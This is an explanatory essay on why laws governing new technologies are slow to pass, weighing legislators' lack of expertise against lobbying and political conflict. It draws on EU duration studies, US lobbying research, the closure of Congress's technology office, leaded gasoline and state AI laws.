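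Parliament voted about nine months before the trial's final report came out. The report found that age checks could work but that no single method suited every platform. Scientists also still disagreed about how much harm social media does to teenagers. The law required platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep children off, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, and gave them a year to prepare. The online safety regulator would advise on what steps were reasonable.

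The law had powerful supporters and opponents. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp used its newspapers to campaign for an age limit while it was in a dispute with Meta over payments for news. Parents' groups wanted the law, polls showed large majorities in favor, and the main opposition party backed it, which gave the government the Senate votes it lacked. How fast Parliament acted also depends on the starting date. It passed the bill in eight days, but this was 18 years after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006.

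American legislators have found it easier to act on children's online safety than on general privacy, but harder than Australian legislators did. In June 2026, the House passed a package of online protections for children by 267 to 117. The package left out a legal duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee approved its own version in August (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). On September 1, a House panel replaced a proposed social media ban for children with a rule on parental consent (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*).

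### Did ignorance delay a law?

At a Senate hearing in April 2018, Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old Republican from Utah, asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if its users did not pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg answered. Hatch had been the main Senate sponsor of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act 20 years earlier and may have asked a simple question to get an answer on the record, but the exchange became a standard example of legislators who do not understand technology.

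Other famous examples of lawmakers' confusion about technology are also hard to connect to a delay. In 2006 Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska called the internet "a series of tubes" while arguing against a rule requiring network companies to treat all traffic equally. His committee rejected the rule in an 11–11 tie, almost entirely along party lines, after telephone and cable companies lobbied against it and internet companies lobbied for it. A better understanding of the internet would probably not have changed the result. In March 2023 a congressman asked TikTok's chief executive whether the app used a home's Wi-Fi network. Thirteen months later Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

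Congress sometimes dropped a bill after learning more about the technology. In December 2011, members of a House committee admitted that they did not understand the technical side of the Stop Online Piracy Act, but most kept voting for it. After engineers warned that its method of blocking websites could damage internet security and large websites protested, Congress shelved the bill in January 2012.

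The problem of consent is a better candidate for delay caused by ignorance. At the 2026 hearing on the SECURE Data Act, Representative Cliff Bentz of Oregon said that he often scrolls through privacy policies and clicks "yes" automatically, and he doubted that this was real consent. Nobody has a very good answer, and a law that relies on people reading notices may not protect them much. But this doubt is about how people behave, and it did not stop 24 states from legislating.

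## What do statistical studies say about complexity, lobbying and the time laws take?

The histories of railroads, radio and online privacy cover only a few laws, most of them famous. Political scientists have measured how long hundreds of ordinary laws took to pass, which lets them compare long bills with short ones and contested bills with uncontested ones. Most of this work concerns the European Union. None of it measures how hard a technology is to understand, so it tests the knowledge-deficit explanation only indirectly.

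### Counting laws that have not passed yet

Suppose three technologies got general statutes after 5, 10 and 15 years, and a fourth still has none after 20. Leaving out the fourth gives an average delay of 10 years, which is too low because the fourth has already waited longer than any of the others. The true average is at least 12.5 years, even if the fourth technology's law passed today.

Survival analysis deals with this problem. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end. Survival analysis keeps the fourth technology in the data and uses the one known fact about it, that it went 20 years without a law.

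| Year | Technologies still waiting | Laws passed that year | Share of those waiting that got a law | Share of all four still without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 25% |

Across the four technologies, there have been three laws in a combined 50 years of waiting. If the chance of a law were the same every year, the average delay would be about 17 years (50 divided by three), compared with 10 years if the technology still without a law is left out.

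Many studies of EU lawmaking use the Cox model, which compares how quickly pending bills with different features become law. If long bills pass at half the rate of short ones, a long bill that is still pending is about half as likely to pass in any given month as a short bill that is still pending. The model can also allow an effect to change over time. For example, length might slow a bill in its first year but make no difference in its third.

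The method assumes that unfinished cases resemble others that have waited equally long, which isn't true of a bill whose sponsor has given up. American bills are also harder to time because they expire at the end of each two-year Congress and a sponsor has to reintroduce them. A study that counted only from a bill's latest introduction would record the genetic discrimination law of 2008 as taking less than a year and a half, although its sponsor had been trying to pass it for more than 12 years.

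### Do longer proposals take longer?

In the EU, the European Commission proposes most laws. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, formerly called co-decision, the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, both have to agree to the text. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2026), in *In the shadow of the European Council*, put the average time at 639 days, based on 2,139 laws and pending proposals from 1999 to 2024. The General Data Protection Regulation took more than four years, over twice the average.

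In a 2020 study, Hurka and Haag tested whether a proposal's complexity explains such differences. They measured the policy complexity of 889 Commission proposals from 2009 to 2018 in three ways. For each measure, they compared very simple proposals with very complex ones, controlling for political and institutional causes of delay that earlier researchers had found.

| Measure of complexity | What it captures | Effect on duration |
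|---|---|---|
| Structural | Size: the number of introductory recitals, paragraphs, subparagraphs, points and indents | Strong delay, greatest after about two years |
| Relational | Links among the proposal's parts and to existing EU law | Much smaller delay, appearing late |
| Linguistic | Variety of the wording | Delay at first, but after about two years plainly worded proposals are slower |

The linguistic measure is word entropy, which is low when a text keeps repeating the same words. It is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the different words, where *p* is a word's share of the text. An eight-word text scores 3 if every word is different and 1 if it uses two words four times each.

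The odd result for plainly worded proposals has a political explanation. Some score as simple because they repeat a stock phrase giving the Commission power to fill in the details later. Hurka and Haag found that such proposals can be highly controversial, because the Council and Parliament may not want to hand over that power. Delegation itself can therefore cause a dispute, as it did over radio licensing in the 1920s.

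The effect of a proposal's length declines after two years partly because of how Hurka and Haag measured it. They compared the shares of long and short proposals still pending at each date, and the gap between those shares has to close eventually as both kinds become law. But Hobmaier's master's thesis, *Legislative Duration in the European Union* (2023), used a Cox model and also found that complexity delays a proposal less as time passes.

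These results give the knowledge-deficit explanation little support. If laws were delayed mainly because they are hard to understand, complicated links to other laws and difficult wording should cause much of the delay. Instead, size had the strongest effect. A larger law means more work for everyone, but also more clauses to bargain over. Hurka and Haag expected both effects, and their measure cannot separate them.

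### What does a complicated text measure?

A one-sentence ban on a technology would score as simple on all three measures even if nobody understood the technology, and a long law on milk quotas might score as very complex.

The measures do predict, to some extent, which texts people find easier to read. In *What makes policy complex?*, Senninger (2023) showed members of the British public pairs of short passages from EU laws and asked which was easier to understand. After excluding people who failed attention checks, he had 6,962 comparisons from 536 participants. A standard readability score predicted 68 percent of their choices. Word count and sentence length predicted 75 percent, and adding references to other laws raised this to 77 percent. Participants disagreed often enough that no model could have done much better than 78 percent. The results may not apply to legislative committees,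 because Senninger tested ordinary readers on short extracts and committees can ask their lawyers what a clause means.

Older studies often measured complexity more crudely, by counting recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Haag, Hurka and Kaplaner, in *Policy complexity and implementation performance in the European Union*, reviewed 15 studies, most of them using recital counts, of how member states put EU laws into effect. Some found that complexity slowed countries down, others found no effect, and a few found that it sped them up. One problem with this measure is that other researchers have used it to gauge how important or politically sensitive a law is. Legislators have also increasingly used recitals to send political messages. Hurka and Haag's measure of size includes recitals, so some of the delay they attribute to length may come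 from the law's importance or conflict over it.

Conflict can also make the text more complicated. Hurka (2022), in *The institutional and political roots of complex policies*, studied the language of 1,771 Commission proposals made since 1994. Proposals were more complex when Parliament had the power to veto them, and when the commissioners were politically divided and leaned to one side. He sees complexity as a feature of compromise, because exceptions and conditions let people with different aims agree on one text, much as they did with the genetic discrimination bill.

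Hobmaier also tested whether circumstances led the Commission to write more complex proposals and found no such effect, so the question is not settled. If Hurka is right that disagreement among commissioners makes proposals more complex, that disagreement may also cause the delays seen in studies of complex bills. Hurka did not test whether lobbying has the same effect.

### Conflict, voting rules and workload

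The studies of EU lawmaking agree more about political conflict than about complexity. Klüver and Sagarzazu (2013) found that laws took longer when the EU's institutions were further apart ideologically. König (2007), who analyzed all Commission proposals from 1984 to 1999, found that decisions were faster when the Council could decide by a qualified majority, meaning a large majority of votes, than when every government had to agree. Giving Parliament a role slowed decisions modestly. According to Hobmaier, Jonathan Golub found in 1999 that majority voting sped up directives and that a single outlying government, such as Margaret Thatcher's in Britain, could slow them considerably.

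This is good evidence that veto points matter. Unanimity gives every government a veto, and it is hard to attribute the faster decisions under majority voting to ministers understanding the subject better. But the voting rule also varies with the subject, and governments tend to keep unanimity for the questions they care most about.

Hobmaier's thesis comes closest to directly comparing the effects of complexity and conflict. He used the left–right positions of the parties in national governments to estimate how divided the Council was. After enough time, highly complex proposals under low conflict were more likely to have become law than simple proposals under high conflict. The interest-group explanation would predict roughly this result, although party positions are a poor substitute for the positions of firms and unions. They may also be a poor measure of conflict over particular bills,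 since disagreement about European integration seemed to *speed up* decisions in the same data.

Evidence on workload is contradictory. If legislators are slow because they have too little time to study proposals, a heavier workload should delay all of them. Kirpsza (2022), in *Time is of the essence*, notes that Golub in 2007 and Klüver and Sagarzazu found such delays, but that Hurka and Haag found the opposite for the period after the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009. Golub's 1999 study also linked a growing backlog with faster decisions. Legislators might hurry when a backlog grows, or the backlog might be large in years when the institutions are unusually productive.

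Kirpsza studied 599 controversial laws that the Commission proposed and the EU enacted between 1999 and 2009. Proposals passed faster when they were urgent, when they were negotiated shortly before a European election, and when negotiators traded concessions within a single proposal. They took longer when deals covered several proposals or when the chief negotiators were far apart ideologically. Because he included only enacted laws, his results apply to proposals that succeeded and may understate the factors that stop a proposal altogether.

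Bressanelli and colleagues included proposals that were still pending. They found that laws related to a crisis passed faster, and that other proposals moved faster when national leaders named them as priorities at a summit, mainly in the early stages of negotiation. The leaders' attention did not explain the speed of the crisis laws. These results suggest that EU legislators can speed up when they or their governments want a law badly enough, so the difficulty of the subject does not fix their pace. The data do not show whether the faster laws were any good.

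### Lobbying, and the time before a proposal

Few researchers have tested directly whether interest groups delay EU laws, and their results differ. In *The effect of stakeholder involvement on legislative duration*, Rasmussen and Toshkov (2013) found that proposals took longer to pass when the Commission had consulted outside groups while preparing them. Consultation may bring in more demands to satisfy, or the Commission may consult more widely on subjects it already expects to be difficult. In *In over their heads*, Chalmers (2014) argued that the effect also depends on whether officials have enough staff to process the replies.

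How long a law takes probably depends more on whether interest groups disagree than on how many take part. Lei (2023), in *Political factors affecting European Union legislative decision-making speed*, used the opinions that groups submitted to public consultations and found that sharper conflict among them significantly lengthened the process. Delay was also longer when negative opinions from outside groups coincided with divisions among member states. But Lei also cites a study by Toshkov and colleagues in which the activity of organized interests made no difference to delay.

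All of these EU studies measure time from when the Commission publishes a proposal. By that measure, the 1995 data protection directive took five years, which excludes the time before the Commission was willing to propose it. If an industry persuades the Commission not to propose a law, the data do not include that law. The data also exclude any delay that occurs because officials do not yet know what a proposal should contain.

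### Ninety-eight lobbying issues in Washington

The best attempt to get around this problem started with lobbyists rather than bills. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked Washington lobbyists to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on, whether or not anyone in government was paying attention to it. They chose the lobbyists' organizations at random, giving the most active ones a greater chance of selection. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002. They followed these issues for about four years and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials.

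| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy changed on 30 of the 98 issues (31 percent) in the first two years and on 10 of the remaining 68 (15 percent) in the next two. Policy may become harder to change the longer an issue is stuck, but the easier issues may also have been settled first. Some changes were not final. The Yucca Mountain waste repository was counted as a significant change, but the next administration moved to abandon it.

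Some proposals failed without an opponent. In 2000, telephone companies and nearly 100 other groups wanted to end a 3 percent telephone tax dating from the Spanish-American War of 1898. No organized group opposed them, and the House passed the repeal with only two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities, so the bill waited until the session was nearly over. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, and the issue died in committee. Neither ignorance nor a hostile lobby can explain this delay. Congress has limited time, and even a popular bill needs someone powerful to make it a priority.

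Baumgartner and colleagues found little connection between money and winning. For each issue, they grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side" and compared the sides. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47 percent of the time.

One reason is that a strong campaign tends to provoke a strong response, so the sides were fairly evenly matched on most issues. Rich and poor groups also often worked together, as when drug companies and AIDS activists both asked Congress to pay for medicines. Existing policy also already reflects earlier victories. A bank that won a favorable law years ago may spend heavily just to keep it, and because the law doesn't change, the money will seem to have achieved nothing.

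Money mattered more when one side had much more of it, which happened on 19 issues. The better-funded side won six of the seven where it defended existing policy, but only five of the twelve where it sought change. In a statistical model that accounted for government allies and other factors, moving defenders of existing policy from a fairly weak position in resources to a fairly strong one raised their chance of success after two years from 76 to 94 percent. The same improvement raised the chance for those seeking change from 17 to 32 percent.

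After four years, the advantage had weakened for defenders and disappeared for challengers. Money may therefore be more effective at delaying a change than at preventing it, which would fit the interest-group explanation of delay well. But the model for defenders uses only 63 sides and its estimates are imprecise, so the weakening could be due to chance.

The president's position made a larger difference. With other factors held at typical values, existing policy had an 88 percent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. Administrations presumably back some changes because they expect them to pass, so the gap exaggerates their power. Still, any prediction of a law's timing needs to account for the administration's position as well as lobbying budgets.

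Other research suggests that leading groups have more influence. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of top interest groups helped predict which policies the government adopted. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile the two results by suggesting that a few entrenched groups matter even though total spending on each side cancels out. Baumgartner and colleagues had tested a similar idea using *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies. Having more of these lobbies on a side did not improve its chances, partly because they opposed one another on 17 of the issues.

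Most of the 98 issues concerned changes to existing programs, so they are an imperfect guide to first statutes on new technologies. Evenly matched sides may be less common when a technology is new, since its makers can organize before the people it harms do. If so, the 19 lopsided issues would be the better guide, and they suggest that a well-funded industry that prefers to have no law would usually get its way for at least a few years. The sample also could include only issues on which somebody was already lobbying, so it misses cases where nobody has yet organized to demand a law and the makers of a new technology do not need to spend anything to prevent one.

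## Do legislatures with more expertise act sooner?

To test whether ignorance holds up policy, a few researchers have given research findings to a random selection of officials and compared those officials with the rest. If it does, the informed officials should act more often. Records of bills and lobbying cannot provide this test because they do not show what legislators would have done if they had known more.

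### Telling mayors what works

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil. The larger involved 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in late 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of them to invite to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained the letters and presented trials of how well they worked, including one in Peru where simple reminders had raised tax compliance by 10 percent.

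About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended the session. When the researchers telephoned municipal officials 15 to 24 months later, 32 percent of the municipalities in the uninvited group were sending reminders. Attending raised a municipality's chance of sending them by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

An experiment like this compares all the mayors who were invited with all those who were not, then scales up the difference to allow for invited mayors who stayed away. Comparing mayors who came with mayors who stayed away would have been misleading, because the keenest mayors might have sent letters anyway. With 38 percent attendance, an effect of 10 points on those who came means the whole invited group was only about 4 points ahead.

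In the other experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to get the results of studies on early childhood programs. Many did, and on average they moved their beliefs toward the findings, although about a quarter did not change their beliefs.

This is good evidence that officials want research and that a lack of it can hold back a policy. But reminder letters are close to the easiest possible case, because they are cheap and simple, and Hjort and colleagues chose them partly because they were not "obviously politically sensitive". Brazilian mayors also have wide powers of their own, and late taxpayers have no trade association to oppose the letters. We can infer little from this result about a bill that has to pass two chambers over the opposition of a well-funded industry.

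### Briefing state legislators

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) ran a similar test in an American state legislature with part-time members and few staff. Working as an intern for its bipartisan Veterans Caucus, he briefed 76 members of the lower house one by one. Each briefing covered four bills drawn at random from 16 meant to help veterans. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1 percent of the others.

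The briefings worked best on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. The briefings also had little competition, since none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Cosponsorship does not guarantee passage, and ten of the 16 bills never reached the floor, usually because of their cost.

One bill did have strong opponents, because it contained a drafting error that alarmed powerful lobbyists. Zelizer's briefing described the error, and legislators who heard the briefing were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, which passed after its sponsor corrected the text. One bill is weak evidence, but it suggests that better information can also slow a law down, as it did with the early biotechnology bills.

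The source of the information matters too. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, repeated the experiment the next year. A legislative staffer briefed some members, and a disabled veteran who lobbied as a private citizen gave the same information to others. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 points after the researchers allowed for differences between the bills. The veteran's briefings had no measurable effect, although he knew many of the legislators and met them face to face.

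Three more experiments took place in a northern state with a full-time legislature, where lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research on student aid and building grants. The research made no difference to how many legislators publicly supported the programs. The veteran reached only 22 legislators, so his result is imprecise, but all four experiments suggest that legislators discount facts from people who want something. Experts who work for the legislature may therefore be more useful than equally knowledgeable outsiders.

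### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. It worked mostly on requests from committee chairs, and it described policy options without recommending one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 publications, including many short papers. Admirers found them balanced and authoritative, but critics complained that the studies took too long for the pace of legislation and duplicated work that other agencies could do.

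Many Republicans also thought the office favored Democrats, especially after it questioned President Ronald Reagan's missile defense program, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended its funding. The office closed on September 29, according to Princeton University, which keeps the office's publications online.

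Committees lost many of their own experts in the same year. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) counts House staff using telephone directories.

| Year | House committee staff |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,891 |
| 1994 | 1,947 |
| 1995 | 1,258 |
| 2023 | 1,170 |

Congress got less technical advice after the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, took over some of OTA's work but completed only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. *Congressional Capacity and the Search for Specialized Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2024) found that committees that had relied heavily on internal research called far fewer technical and scientific witnesses after the closure.

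The study compared the change in scientists' share of witnesses in committees that had used the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) with the change in other committees. In a hypothetical case where the share fell from 10 to 6 percent in the first group and from 8 to 7 percent in the second, the method would attribute the extra 3-point fall to OTA's closure. The method removes the effect of anything that affected all committees equally, but it cannot remove the effect of the staff cuts if they did more damage in committees with technical subjects.

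Fewer scientific witnesses do not necessarily mean slower laws, and comparing the laws passed before and after OTA closed in 1995 would be a poor test. The 1994 elections had given Republicans control of the House for the first time in 40 years. The new majority was skeptical of regulation and might have passed fewer regulatory laws even if it had kept OTA, so the comparison would mix the effects of the election and the closure.

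The timing of legislation does not suggest that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) made Congress act much sooner. Congress passed all four of its early internet laws within about three years of closing OTA. While the office was open, Congress took another ten years to pass a nuclear waste law and never passed a general privacy law. OTA's main report on genetics came out in 1981, after the biotechnology bills had failed.

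The way Congress works may also partly explain its loss of expertise. Crosson et al. find that members of both parties cut the legislative staff in their own offices, whichever party was in the majority, and link these cuts to the growing power of party leaders. If leaders write the important bills, an ordinary member gains little from employing a policy expert.

Zelizer describes a smaller closure with clearer results. Before his experiment, the state legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans affairs as part of a wider reorganization. The median House member cosponsored 12.5 percent of veterans bills in the committee's last assembly and 4.7 percent in the next. Support for other bills did not fall in the same way. Losing the committee seems to have weakened support for veterans bills without reducing the number introduced, which rose slightly.

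### Countries that kept their offices

France gave its parliament a technology assessment office in 1983, as did Britain in 1989 and Germany in 1990. All three offices still exist, but their countries have not been consistently quick to legislate. France passed its general nuclear safety law in 2006, 23 years after creating its office. Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, when the US Congress had such an office but no European parliament did.

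The French law on radioactive waste research is better evidence that expertise helps legislatures act sooner. Protests had stopped the search for a burial site, and Christian Bataille, a member of parliament, studied the problem for parliament's technology office. He reported in December 1990, and parliament passed a law based on his work a year later. The office probably made the law quicker and better, but the protests had put the subject on parliament's agenda.

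Comparing countries is also a problem because parliaments did not create these offices at random. A parliament that expects hard fights over technology has more reason to create an office, and those fights would delay its laws whatever the experts said.

### Passing a law without knowing the details

Congress can leave details it does not understand to an agency, as it did with railroad rates and reactor safety. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argue in *Delegating Powers* (1999) that Congress makes this choice issue by issue. Writing detailed rules itself takes time and may produce mistakes, while delegating them means losing some control, and Congress chooses whichever option has the smaller drawbacks.

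They tested this on 257 important laws passed after the Second World War, measuring how much of each law left decisions to the executive branch. Congress delegated more on technically demanding subjects, as it had with atomic energy in 1946, but less when the president belonged to the other party. Delegation can therefore let legislators act without expertise of their own, provided that they trust whoever will make the decisions. If they don't, a technical question that an agency could have answered may delay the whole law.

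Congress can delegate even when it cannot agree, as it did on medical privacy. A 1996 health insurance law gave Congress three years to pass rules on medical records and ordered the health department to write them if Congress failed. Members disagreed about private lawsuits and state laws, among other things, and missed the August 1999 deadline. The department issued its rules in December 2000. Congress had advice available throughout, because OTA had published a report on the subject in 1993.

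Passing a statute early does not guarantee early rules, and measures of legislative delay do not include the time between the two. In The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?*, Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee describe their study of almost 350 laws that gave new powers to the US Department of the Interior. When Congress expressly told the department to write a rule, the median time to a draft was just over a year. When Congress granted a broad power, the wait was many years. Deadlines and earlier hearings made a prompt draft more likely.

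The economists and political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in the 1980s that Congress deliberately causes some of the second wait, the time an agency takes to write rules after a law passes. An agency usually has to announce a proposed rule, collect evidence and answer comments before the rule takes effect. This gives groups that might lose from the rule time to complain to their allies in Congress. Legislators can then take credit for passing a law quickly while leaving the main dispute for later.

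Vague laws have also become riskier. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Saksa reported in Roll Call that both conservative and liberal experts told a House hearing on the decision that Congress needed more staff. If courts now expect Congress to be more precise, its lack of expertise may delay laws more than it used to.

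### Lobbyists as unpaid staff

Legislators who lack staff can get much of the same help from lobbyists. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if their job were to change minds. They don't seem to be buying votes either. By one estimate, farm groups won support on a 1985 farm bill with only $180 in extra contributions, which is an implausibly low price.

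Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists give their allies information and labor. Suppose a legislator's office can spare 20 hours of staff time for a subject, and each amendment takes 10 hours to prepare, so the office can produce two. If a lobbyist does half the work on each one, the office can produce four in the same time. This doubles the work done for one side of the argument without changing the legislator's opinions.

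Camp and colleagues' results fit the idea that lobbyists rarely change minds. They do not test the rest of the theory, because cosponsoring a bill or posting a message takes so little work that free labor from lobbyists would not help much.

This help can speed up or delay a law. Amazon's draft helped Virginia pass a privacy law, while Harvard's lobbyist wrote a replacement for part of a biotechnology bill that Harvard had stopped supporting. An industry that wants no law can supply its allies with objections, studies and witnesses. This help matters more in a legislature that employs fewer experts, so weak staffing should increase the influence of whoever can afford to provide it.

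Legislators may even prefer to depend on lobbies for research. Ellis and Groll (2020), in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, model a policymaker and a lobby that both have limited resources, and find that policymakers can deliberately induce the lobby to help. Legislators who expect free research have less reason to pay for their own.

Firms can use even honest information to oppose a change. Congress sometimes suspends the tariff on an imported material, which helps firms that use it but can hurt American firms that make a competing product. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) examined these bills from 1999 to 2006. A suspension was significantly less likely to succeed when more of the competing firms objected, even with lobbying spending held constant. They conclude that Congress learned something useful from the objections about who would be hurt. But a firm that reports its likely losses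 is also asking Congress to prevent them, much as RCA did with regulators when it warned them about FM radio in the case Callander and Li use.

### Leaded gasoline

Leaded gasoline shows how an industry can keep a question unresolved for decades. Oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to motor fuel in 1922 to make engines run more smoothly. Workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, soon developed severe lead poisoning, and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

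| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1925 | A Yale physiologist publicly warns of slow poisoning |
| May 1925 | The federal government holds a hearing, and sales pause |
| January 1926 | A government committee finds no good grounds for a ban |
| 1965 | An independent geochemist challenges the industry's research |
| December 1970 | The Clean Air Act lets an agency control fuel additives |
| February 1972 | The agency proposes limits on lead |
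| December 1973 | The agency issues limits to protect health |
| November 1990 | Congress bans lead in fuel for road vehicles from 1996 |

The physiologist, Yandell Henderson, predicted that the harm would grow so gradually that leaded gasoline would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens" (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). His prediction is close to the race between learning and industry growth that Callander described a century later.

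The 1926 committee examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no clear harm to those who handled the fuel. It warned that poisoning might take longer to appear and asked for further studies. The government left most of those studies to the industry. For about 40 years the leading expert was Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Companies with a stake in lead also paid for his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati.

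Kehoe argued that the human body naturally contained lead, that small amounts were harmless, and that critics had to prove otherwise before the government acted. He relied partly on lead found in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had measured lead in rocks and seawater, estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount.

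Officials in the 1950s could truthfully say they had no proof that lead from ordinary traffic caused harm, but they lacked proof largely because the companies selling lead had paid for most of the research. Not everyone involved was necessarily dishonest. *The Polluters* (Howard 2011), a review of a history of the chemical industry, describes well-meaning scientists who believed they knew best how to manage pollution.

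Evidence remained scarce after Kehoe's dominance ended. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed its limits in 1972, it held that the Clean Air Act did not require irrefutable proof. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official who wrote the proposal still struggled to find scientists who would support it in public, because there were few published studies to back them up.

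By then the car industry had turned against leaded fuel. General Motors, which had originally promoted it, planned to meet new pollution standards with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. In February 1972 the EPA proposed one rule to provide unleaded fuel for cars with converters and another to reduce lead to protect health. It finished the converter rule in January 1973. The health rule took 11 months longer and came only after environmentalists had sued.

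The rule that carmakers needed came first, but it also had stronger evidence behind it. Engineers could easily prove that lead damaged catalytic converters, while doctors were still arguing about what it did to children. Even though both rules covered the same fuel and came from the same agency, comparing them can't show whether interests or knowledge determined the order.

### Which evidence could separate them?

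Company records can show what a firm knew while it was telling legislators that the facts were uncertain. If its own scientists had already found harm, the firm was partly responsible for the legislators' ignorance; otherwise, the uncertainty may have been real. It is also useful to check who funded the research. When industry-funded and independent scientists study the same question and only the independent ones find harm, a legislature's doubts may depend on whose work it has seen.

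A better experiment could build on another of Zelizer's studies, in which a caucus of first-term members randomly chose bills for extra discussion. Support for those bills rose, especially among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Researchers could do the same with bills that face a rich, organized opponent and follow each one until it passes or dies. If the extra discussion got more bills out of committee, ignorance would have been part of the obstacle. If support rose but the bills stayed in committee, the opponents would be the likelier cause of the delay.

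Until someone runs that experiment, the most useful cases are those in which only one of the two causes changed. The genetic discrimination bill, which advanced once its opponents lost their committee chairs, comes close. Leaded gasoline is a much harder case because independent evidence appeared and carmakers changed sides within about five years of each other, after four decades in which neither had happened.

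## Why have US states passed AI laws before Congress?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models. A year later Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. By early December 2026 Congress had passed a few narrow laws that touch on AI, such as one on intimate images shared without consent, but no general AI law.

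| State | Law | Main subject | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Artificial Intelligence Act | Discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending | May 2024 |
| California | SB 53 | Developers' safety plans and incident reports | September 2025 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | December 2025 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Much the same, plus independent audits | By July 2026 |

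Republican states have also passed AI laws, though on other questions. Utah passed a law in March 2024 on telling customers when they are dealing with AI, and Texas passed a broader one in June 2025.

### Fifty chances against one

A state would probably have acted first even if Congress had been more inclined to pass an AI law than any single state. Suppose each of the 50 states had a 5 percent chance of passing one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If Congress were twice as likely as any single state to pass one, its chance would still be only 10 percent. The order alone is therefore weak evidence about what is holding Congress back.

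States also face fewer obstacles to passing laws. After the 2024 elections, one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 38 states. Most state chambers can pass a bill by a simple majority, while most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes. A state cannot override another state's law, so its legislators never have to settle preemption, the question of whether federal law should override state law. That dispute has taken up more of Congress's time on AI than any other.

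Legislators' expertise might matter as well, though the evidence is mixed. Political scientists often use a legislature's professionalism (its pay, staff and time in session) as a rough stand-in for how much its members can learn. California, New York and Illinois all have full-time legislatures, which fits the idea that better-equipped legislators act sooner on a hard subject. But Michigan and Pennsylvania have them too, and neither had a comparable law on frontier AI by July 2026. The parties shared power in both states, but Massachusetts had a full-time legislature under one party and no such law either, so that combination was not enough. Colorado's legislators, who meet for 120 days a year, passed the earliest of the four laws.

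Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues published one of the first statistical studies of state AI legislation, *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). Using bills from 2018 to 2022, they found links between AI legislation and a state's unemployment, inflation and party control. These results suggest that ordinary politics and economics shaped the early bills, but most of those bills came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when AI companies lobbied far less than they do now.

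### What Congress did with the time

Congress studied AI in 2023 and 2024. In the autumn of 2023, senators held nine closed forums with AI executives, researchers, unions and campaigners, and four senators published a policy "roadmap" in May 2024. A House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, published a long bipartisan report that December. Yet the main federal fight over AI in 2025 was about whether to stop the states from legislating, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to federal legislation.

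| Date | Federal event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, inside a budget bill |
| July 2025 | The Senate strikes the ban out by 99 to 1 |
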